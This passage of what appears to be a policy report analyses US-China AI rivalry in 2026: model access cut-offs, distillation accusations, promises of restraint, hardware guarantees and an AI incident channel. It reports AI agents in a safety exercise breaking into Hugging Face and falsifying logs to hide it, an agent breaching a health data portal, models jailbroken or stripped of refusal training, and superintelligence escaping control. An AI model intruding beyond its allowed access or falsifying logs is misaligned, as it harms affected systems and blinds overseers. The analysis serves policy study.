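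The money Anthropic gave up also did not clearly distinguish it from a company seeking publicity. It gave up general sales of the model for a time and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which presumably cost it less than their face value, and $4 million in donations. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaws are better evidence of the model's ability than the spending is, because the software's makers can confirm them.

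The best-documented Chinese response was a request for access. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to share Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, adds that the news alarmed the White House and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If so, Chinese officials took the model seriously. But they could have wanted it to repair Chinese software or attack other countries' software without seeing its release as an American threat.

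Foreign governments reacted much more strongly in June, when the US government intervened. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls would apply to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and in response the company cut off every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

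The cut-off alarmed politicians in many countries about their dependence on American AI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The European Union relies on other countries for 70% of its cloud computing, and the cut-off renewed calls there for AI that foreign governments cannot withdraw. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude they should not build on American AI at all.

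Washington had shown that it could cut off its allies' access to a model within a day, without demanding anything from them. This will make later threats to cut off access more credible and promises of steady access less so. Washington's intentions were not much clearer by July, when Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised another reversal. The think tank also noted that OpenAI had reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. When companies restrict some models by choice and others on request, a rival cannot easily tell whether a restriction is a business decision or government policy.

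### Accusing Chinese companies of copying

A government can also make claims about where a rival's abilities came from. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

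The accusation had built up over months. In February, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Lawfare. On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by groups based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to Lawfare, the government's plan was unlikely to frighten Chinese laboratories.

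In July, American officials raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. NDTV reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. The agencies gave much more detail when they went public in September, saying that by mid-2026 Z.AI had extracted data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

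#### What the agencies threatened

The agencies named no penalty. They advised American developers to check customers' identities more strictly and share intelligence about copying. But US officials had reportedly been considering sanctions in July, so the six companies could reasonably take the public naming as a hint that sanctions might follow. The hint was weak as compellence. A company could guess that Washington wanted it to stop, but it had no assurance that stopping would spare it punishment for what it had already done.

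The advisory was more effective as denial. According to Help Net Security, it included advice on slipping stylistic inconsistencies into answers given to suspected copiers, or secretly moving those users to weaker models. A Chinese developer that knows this may happen has to check all the data it collects, including unaltered data. This checking resembles the wasted spending that Mahnken describes.

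Publishing the advice also gave copiers information they could use to avoid detection. The agencies listed signs of copying, such as accounts that run around the clock without the pauses a human user would take, and a careful copier can now add those pauses. The agencies presumably judged that many American companies would learn more from the list than a few Chinese ones would.

#### What Beijing answered

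China had already responded to the July talk of sanctions by accusing Washington of "AI hegemony" and promising "all necessary measures", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The Commerce Ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

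On 9 September the ministry was more specific, threatening "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). This was deterrence, because Washington could still accuse the companies as long as it did not punish them. The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, or how it would tell a pretext from a genuine complaint.

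#### What followed

By mid-October, Washington had not put the Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Beijing's threat may have contributed to this, but Xi was also due to visit Washington in September, and many American companies wanted to keep using Chinese models. For instance, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

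American developers meanwhile made their models harder to copy. Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a technique that could help them extract a model's reasoning. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next main model, partly because of such safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta.

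These measures were hard for Beijing to answer. It had threatened to respond if the US government suppressed Chinese companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI were enforcing their own terms of use. Washington got some of the effect of a sanction without imposing one. But it has less control over the result than it would with a sanction, because it would have to persuade several competing companies to act, and copiers can move to whichever company is slowest.

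On 20 November, the chairmen of two House committees published a report with twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. If so, test scores overstate what Chinese developers could do without access to those models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further on the day of the agencies' accusation, when he said the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us".

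Washington benefits from saying this because it makes American restrictions look effective. Beijing has the opposite interest, and its Commerce Ministry insists that some Chinese models lead the world in certain fields. The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that copying mattered, but the reports rely on anonymous sources and don't show how much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. If the safeguards hold, the size of the gap over the next year will be better evidence than either government's statements.

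### Civilian models and military uses

Even if a rival measured a model's abilities perfectly, it would have to guess how the model's owner meant to use them. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models make this guess especially hard because they are easy to move from one task to another. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help an army decide whom to treat first on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports.

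Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, builds on work by Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart, and how deeply both sectors depend on it. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, they need to inspect a great deal. If armed forces and businesses rely on the same systems, an inspection may also expose military weaknesses, so governments are less willing to allow one. The civilian and military uses of AI models are hard to tell apart, and both sectors depend deeply on the models.

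The ambiguity arises at each of the four stages that Hickey examines.

| Stage | Civilian example | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power for climate models | Simulations for war planning |
| Model's abilities | Medical diagnosis | Battlefield triage |
| Finished system | Planning commercial deliveries | Military supply |
| Deployment | A company's service for the public | The same service adapted for a defence ministry |

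Hickey thinks computing power is the input most likely to help distinguish military from civilian use. But the same chips can serve either purpose, so better evidence comes from steps that only a military user would take, such as connecting a model to weapons or testing it with existing defence systems. The longer and more expensive this conversion is, the more warning a rival gets. A rival may see very little when a model finds software flaws, because defending a network and attacking one begin with the same search.

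The distillation dispute is partly about this problem. Just Security argues that the government should act because copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian sectors. The House report devotes an annex to Z.AI and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. China can make the same argument about American companies, since Anthropic discussed the offensive uses of Mythos with US officials before Chinese users could try it.

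A company could make its intentions somewhat clearer by publishing and enforcing limits on military use. Hickey notes that such policies affect how easily outsiders can distinguish civilian from military deployment. But according to Chatham House, a US national security directive of 5 June 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. An American company that keeps such limits now risks losing government business, which makes the limits a more believable sign of its own intentions. Beijing, however, has reason to conclude that the limits do not bind Washington.

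## Promising not to use an AI lead against rivals

A country that expects to lead in AI can try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use the lead against them. Rivals who believed the promise would have much less reason to attack its AI projects early. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider a narrow promise that the United States would never use AI to threaten another country's survival ("trampling"), even if its AI made this easy. It could still use AI to grow richer and invent faster than everyone else.

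They defend the promise as self-interest, because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won, and the promise gives up only the ability to trample rivals. At some points in the Cold War, the United States similarly designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Patell and Guest say it is far from clear that AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage. But a rival might fear one anyway, so they begin with the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the United States will gain one.

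### Why today's penalties and intentions may not last

A penalty that would hurt the United States now may matter little to it once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Forfeiting $1 trillion for breaking its word would cost the United States about 3% of its current annual output, but only 0.3% if AI made its economy ten times larger. Other countries might also lose the ability to punish it at all.

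American intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a characteristic that others can't see, in this case how much it would gain by overriding its rivals' interests. Standard models treat a state's type as fixed, but presidents leave office or change their minds. Beijing may also expect overwhelming power to make American leaders more aggressive. No official has ever held that much power, so there is no track record to show otherwise.

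An appendix to the paper shows how much risk of such a change a rival could accept. Suppose China would lose 6 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled. It should then hold back only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 6%. A 10% chance of an aggressive successor would exceed that limit, even if Beijing completely trusted the current president.

The appendix assumes that any government that turns aggressive will attack. That is too pessimistic if the penalty for attacking is large enough to deter aggressive governments too. The 6% limit makes more sense if it applies to the chance that a government changes so much that the penalty no longer deters it.

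### Why paying in advance proves nothing

The paper's main model is a game in three steps. Washington knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal. Beijing sees the signal, but doesn't know which type Washington is, and decides whether to start a preventive war. If Beijing doesn't, Washington gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose the war would cost each side 6, and dominating China would be worth 20 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Washington might try to show restraint by paying a sunk cost, such as scrapping an expensive weapons programme. A restrained government would pay up to 6 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 26, because it would avoid the war and also gain 20 by dominating China later. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government was willing to make, and Beijing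 could not tell which kind of government it faced. A payment above 26 would deter an aggressive government, but a restrained one would not pay that much.

Sunk costs work better for threats than for promises of restraint. When a state makes a threat, an honest sender usually has more to gain than a bluffer, but when it promises restraint, a sender that plans to break the promise has more to gain than one that plans to keep it.

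Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps its word. Washington could, for example, commit to funding decades of research on making AI models obey their rules. But an aggressive government would also fund this research while it waited, and both kinds of government want obedient models anyway.

### A penalty larger than the prize

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word can make the promise credible. If the penalty exceeds 20, even an aggressive government does better by keeping the promise. Both kinds of government will then make the promise, and Beijing doesn't need to tell them apart because both will keep it. Washington can arrange such a penalty by tying its hands or through a reducible cost, which it incurs at once and recovers if it keeps its word.

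The table shows what each kind of government ends up with after a signal of size m. Without a signal, Beijing attacks and both kinds end up with −6.

| Signal | Restrained government, which keeps its word | Aggressive government, if it breaks its word | Size that would protect Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −m | 20 − m | None that a restrained government would pay |
| Installment cost | −m | 20 − m | None that a restrained government would pay |
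| Tied hands | 0 | 20 − m | Above 20 |
| Reducible cost | 0 | 20 − m | Above 20 |

The appendices also describe a case in which tying hands does expose an aggressive government. The government is so afraid of leaving its lead unused, perhaps because China might catch up, that it would rather fight now. If the penalty is at least 26, it will refuse to make the promise. Beijing then knows that the government is aggressive and attacks, so the signal reveals the government's intentions but does not prevent war.

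The hard part is finding a penalty above 20. Damage to the United States' reputation may not be that large a penalty, because American voters might forgive a broken promise to a rival and a dominant United States might not care how other countries treated it. Patell and Guest think its reputation would still suffer somewhat, because it would be ruling as a tyrant when it could have led a prosperous world, but they doubt this would be enough.

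### Deposits and automatic penalties

Under an escrow arrangement, Washington would hand valuable assets to an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's anger, and in principle Washington could make the deposit as large as necessary.

It is hard to decide when Washington should get the deposit back. If the parties fix a date, an aggressive government can wait for it and move against its rivals the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that its owner can use where it is, so that it never needs to be returned. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a fixed time after American AI reached an agreed level, which would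 give rivals a period in which to negotiate or catch up.

The size of the deposit is another problem. A sum large enough to restrain an aggressive government may be more than Congress would approve, and economic growth would reduce its importance. A deposit of chips would lose importance especially fast. If American computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, about the recent world rate, a deposit equal to a quarter of that capacity would fall to 8% of the total after one year and 2% after two. Washington would have to keep adding chips, and a pause would alarm its rivals. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to recover them.

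Finally, a country strong enough to overpower China might be able to take its deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike China and the deposit at the same time. A deposit abroad is also exposed to other attackers, as Amazon's losses in the Gulf show. If a third country destroyed the chips, Washington would have less reason to keep its promise, through no fault of its own.

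An automatic penalty would not need a third party. For example, a switch could cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But other countries imposed that penalty on Iran, whereas the United States would have to build a switch that disabled its own data centres. A rival that learned to fake evidence of a first strike could trigger the switch and cripple American defences.

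### Removing the option

Washington could try to make trampling impossible rather than just damaging to its own interests. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. American AI systems would either lack the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing devastating cyberattacks, or refuse to use them even if the government asked. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance.

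#### Models that respect sovereignty

AI developers write model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. A specification could require a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. Even a rule that the US government could easily remove would give some evidence of its intentions. In 2026, the government moved the other way, ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their models.

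Developers don't know how to train models to obey such a rule reliably, so it can't yet serve as a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things the developers have forbidden. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Washington would therefore have to prove both that a model had been trained to follow the rule and that nobody had since undone that training.

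Beijing would also need to know that the United States had no other hidden models. It could perhaps do this by tracking large amounts of American compute to rule out secret data centres. Spying might also help, since IAPS expects that American AI projects will be too poorly protected to stop China from following their technical progress. If so, Beijing could check some American claims without permission, but failing to find a secret project would not prove that none existed.

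An AI model used for research might also discover a material or method that people can use to make a weapon, even if the model never designs one itself. To prevent this, developers would have to block a great deal of useful science.

Models also help build their successors, so the guarantee would last only if each model refused to help build any successor that lacked it. A model that resists changes to its rules is dangerous if the rules are wrong, because its developers may be unable to correct it. The same technique could lock in the values of whoever controlled the first model.

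#### Limits built into hardware

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the limits into AI chips. A secure device on each chip would let the chip's owner prove to others what it was computing, and could block computations that broke agreed rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledge significant technical challenges but think partial versions would also be useful. Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several years to develop.

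Aarne and Petrie say a state could use these devices to guarantee that it was not developing anything that would undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It could name some dangerous technologies in advance, such as advanced missile defence, but not ones nobody has thought of yet. Rivals would have to monitor the state's entire research system. This might become easier if AI models running on the guaranteed chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

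The devices would also have to be secure against actors with a very strong incentive to break them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) aims for security good enough that breaking the rules is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. That may be enough to deter a company from training a forbidden model. A government about to gain a decisive advantage is the exception, because the advantage could justify almost any effort or expense to get round the device.

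#### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest also consider active shields, the engineer Eric Drexler's (1987) idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The nearest precedent is the lock that stops anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But that lock restrains individuals on behalf of the state, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the state itself.

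Active shields would have to make up most of the American arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with its other weapons. They would also need to recognise an attack reliably, even though an American government might fake one to unlock its weapons and a rival might hide one to keep them locked. Each side would push for detection rules that it secretly knew how to fool.

A simpler rule would be easier to enforce. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III nuclear missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. Its computer only has to determine the missile's location, not who started the war. But a Minuteman exists to retaliate. It would deter nobody if it always disabled itself, and making an exception for retaliation would again require the computer to determine whether an attack had happened.

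#### Sharing the technology

The leading state could also share technology so that its rivals could protect themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could be built not to run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other states, although this would probably need a trusted third party. They think states would more likely expect one another to share, perhaps at a market price. The chips could let other states use the model privately but not copy it, and could prevent the developer from withdrawing access.

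A model that helps China repair its own software could also find flaws in American software, so sharing only defensive technology may be less safe for the leading state than it seems.

A state that is behind may not be satisfied with a promise to respect its sovereignty. By the time its rival developed a threatening technology that nobody had foreseen, it would have far less leverage than it has now. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect it to demand more while it still can, such as limits on the leader's computing power, access to the leader's best models, or a veto over large training runs. The leader would much prefer to make only the sovereignty promise, because that lets it keep its lead.

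### Making a change of mind harder

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no new technology. They expect each to be weak by itself but hope that several together might reassure a rival. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and hold regular talks with China to repeat its assurances. Most of what it said would be cheap talk, but the meetings would give China new evidence about whether American aims were changing.

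Stronger measures would involve Congress. If a first strike needed the consent of both the president and Congress, the United States would break its promise only if both turned aggressive. If each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that both would is 4%, below the 6% that China could accept in the earlier example. The real benefit would be smaller, because the same voters elect both and the same crisis might turn both aggressive.

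Existing law has large gaps. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without prior congressional approval, as in Libya in 2011 and against Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress before significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. The president must normally notify Congress's intelligence committees before a covert operation, but legal exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

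Washington could close some of these gaps and limit secrecy around new weapons. The defence secretary can currently restrict information about the most secret programmes to a few senior members of Congress and their staff, and Congress could ban such restrictions for weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest warn that these reforms could backfire, because a rival might wonder why Washington was suddenly writing rules for weapons nobody had seen.

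### When partial reassurance could be enough

Patell and Guest argue that rivals will probably be less certain than the hardest case assumes. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to dominate others. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until it does.

These doubts greatly reduce how much reassurance China needs. In the earlier example, China should attack if it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and misuse it. If China is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, Washington has to convince it that the chance of misuse is at most 6%. If China thinks the United States has only a 15% chance of gaining the advantage, it can tolerate a 40% chance of misuse, because 15% of 40% is 6%. Modest measures might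 be enough to convince China that the chance of misuse is no higher than 40%.

Modest measures would change China's decision about whether to attack only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose they lower its estimate of the chance of misuse from 60% to 30%. This prevents a war only if China puts the chance of an American decisive advantage between 10% and 20%. Below 10% it wouldn't have attacked, and above 20% it would still attack. As AI improves, China's estimate of the chance of an American advantage could rise above 20%, so Washington would need stronger measures ready in advance.

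Rivals would need less reassurance if starting a war would do them more harm. Preventive war against a nuclear power could be almost as bad for China as being dominated by the United States, in which case China would have little reason to attack, regardless of what Washington promised. Rivals can also protect their own deterrents, which would make them less dependent on Washington's promises. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines visible in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

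### Could rivals trust the promise at all?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Russia, they argue, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. They give no further argument for this, and Patell and Guest object that they overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. But in the hardest case, Patell and Guest's own analysis largely supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because sunk and installment costs fail and the other measures need either enormous penalties or technology that doesn't exist.

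MAIM, the deterrence system that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, also needs believable promises, because a state that stays below the red line has to trust its rivals to leave it alone. The inspectors Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would have the same difficulty ruling out hidden projects.

An American promise of restraint, even one Beijing fully believed, would not prevent a superintelligence from escaping American control. IAPS points out that such a superintelligence could disempower China and the United States alike. Beijing would still have serious reason to fear this outcome, which would be no better for China than American domination.

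Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the danger is smaller to begin with. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate. If so, Washington would not need to back its promise with one penalty large enough to outweigh the gains from total domination, and rivals could watch how it used each smaller advantage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that Washington show restraint in using new AI capabilities, but he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

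However, a state's early restraint proves little if its power is about to grow sharply. Mazarr's approach therefore works best if AI progress remains gradual, and Patell and Guest's problem is hardest if progress suddenly accelerates.

Washington's recent conduct also makes its promises harder to believe. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, advises that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences believe a country's actions over its words when the two conflict. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) observes that raids overseas and threats to seize land marked the first year of President Trump's second term. The United States then went to war with Iran in February 2026. A rival would find plenty of evidence in these actions that Washington does not respect sovereignty.

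CSIS also argues for restraint, but of a different kind. It wants the United States to take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on its economy. It holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, largely because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. If Beijing reasoned the same way about American AI, it would have little motive for preventive war. Fewer military interventions might also slowly improve the United States' reputation. But CSIS still wants the United States to strive for leadership in AI, and having fewer bases abroad would not make it harder for the government to use a decisive advantage.

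In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rely on resilience, which doesn't require a rival's trust. They also want to preserve as many long-term options as possible for American leaders, whereas a guarantee of restraint is valuable because it removes an option. Their strategy is compatible with modest guarantees, such as closer oversight by Congress, but conflicts with escrow and locked weapons.

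A government that can bind itself may also face more pressure to do so. Patell and Guest worry that once Washington could make firm promises about AI, rivals could use threats to demand promises well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

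## Talks, incident channels and checks on compute

Talks cannot create the penalties that would make a promise of restraint binding, but they can prevent some clashes that neither side wants. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have announced no way to check each other's compute, although researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could do it.

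### What a channel can and cannot do

A channel is most useful when something alarming happens by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, the ministry would see an intrusion and an attempted cover-up, and would probably take it for spying.

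A prompt warning from Washington could correct that impression. It would be most believable if it arrived before the ministry noticed anything, because a spy would rather stay hidden. If Washington said the intrusion was accidental only after Beijing complained, that would prove little, since a real attacker would say the same.

An incident channel is much better at calming false alarms if rivals can use it to send evidence as well as denials. In the earlier example, only 32% of a government's alarms about a rival's bid for superintelligence are true. If guilty and innocent rivals are equally likely to deny everything, a denial leaves the chance of a real bid at 32%. But if an innocent rival could supply technical records that convincingly support an innocent explanation 80% of the time, and a guilty one could forge them 20% of the time, receiving such records would reduce that chance to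 11%.

Officials can also use a channel to explain an ambiguous threat or make an offer. In November, for example, Beijing could have told Washington privately what it meant by "persist" when it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. Leaders can make private offers more freely than public ones because they lose less at home if they withdraw them. For the same reason, a private promise does little to commit the leader who makes it. If a government lies through the channel, its rival may ignore the next message, but this deters lying only if the government expects to need the channel again.

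### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), China's foreign ministry said that they had held "constructive exchanges" and that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a more general agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations found that both governments claimed stability in their accounts of the summit but meant different things by it.

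On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to set up the dialogue and that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two teams discussed AI.

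Both governments agreed to it at the Washington summit that week and put it in writing. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), is almost identical.

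The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account that Xi seemed to like the new term. The name hardly matters, but officials will need to agree much more closely on what their words mean when deciding whether an event requires an alert.

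#### What the channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might not know about an accident in time to warn anyone. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

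Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

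A low reporting threshold would expose many embarrassing failures at AI companies, and officials might start to ignore the alerts, while a high one would leave out minor intrusions that could still look like spying. Without any threshold, a Chinese agency that found an American AI agent in its network and had received no warning would struggle to tell whether Washington was hiding an attack, did not know about the agent, or thought the event too small to report. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack, and points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of how rivals can communicate.

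The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. A journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, whether such a narrow arrangement was closer to the American approach than to China's. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

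Their interests overlap more on some dangers. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither government gains if a terrorist group acquires such weapons, so each has less reason to doubt the other's warnings about them.

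#### The November talks and military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks in Shenzhen to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list these subjects. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, and the result Bessent later publicised came from the presidents' meeting on 19 November.

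Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

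China's account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described. Trump did support part of Bessent's account, saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

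Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to define a major operation and decide how much a person must do to be "involved", since an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is involved but has little control over the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

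A rival would also struggle to detect a violation. It can see a missile strike but not who or what chose the target, and an army could create a record of human approval afterwards. The statement commits neither government to much, since both already have reason to keep control of their own weapons, so it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit that put its forces at a disadvantage. Liao says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, which gives them a reason to reduce the human role.

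### Keeping chips out of the talks

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in New York that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, The Business Times reports. Bessent similarly said after Shenzhen that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

Keeping the talks separate from bargaining over chips makes them easier to protect. If the incident channel were part of that bargaining, Beijing could suspend it in response to a new restriction, just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. In November the presidents met on the day the rule on rented chips took effect, and Bessent still reported an understanding on AI. Both governments also wanted to preserve the trade truce, so the separation may not be the reason.

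When talks exclude chips, the two sides cannot trade chips for safety measures, even if both would gain. Suppose Beijing would lose 5 units of value by letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, while Washington would gain 8. Suppose also that Washington would lose 4 by allowing China extra chips, while Beijing would gain 7. Neither government would make its concession alone, but exchanging the two would leave Washington better off by 4 and Beijing by 2.

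The separation also makes American reassurance less convincing. Washington says it wants to avoid shared risks, but its chip controls limit China's AI development, and Beijing may suspect that safety talks are meant to do the same. According to The Business Times, China's foreign ministry has dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering".

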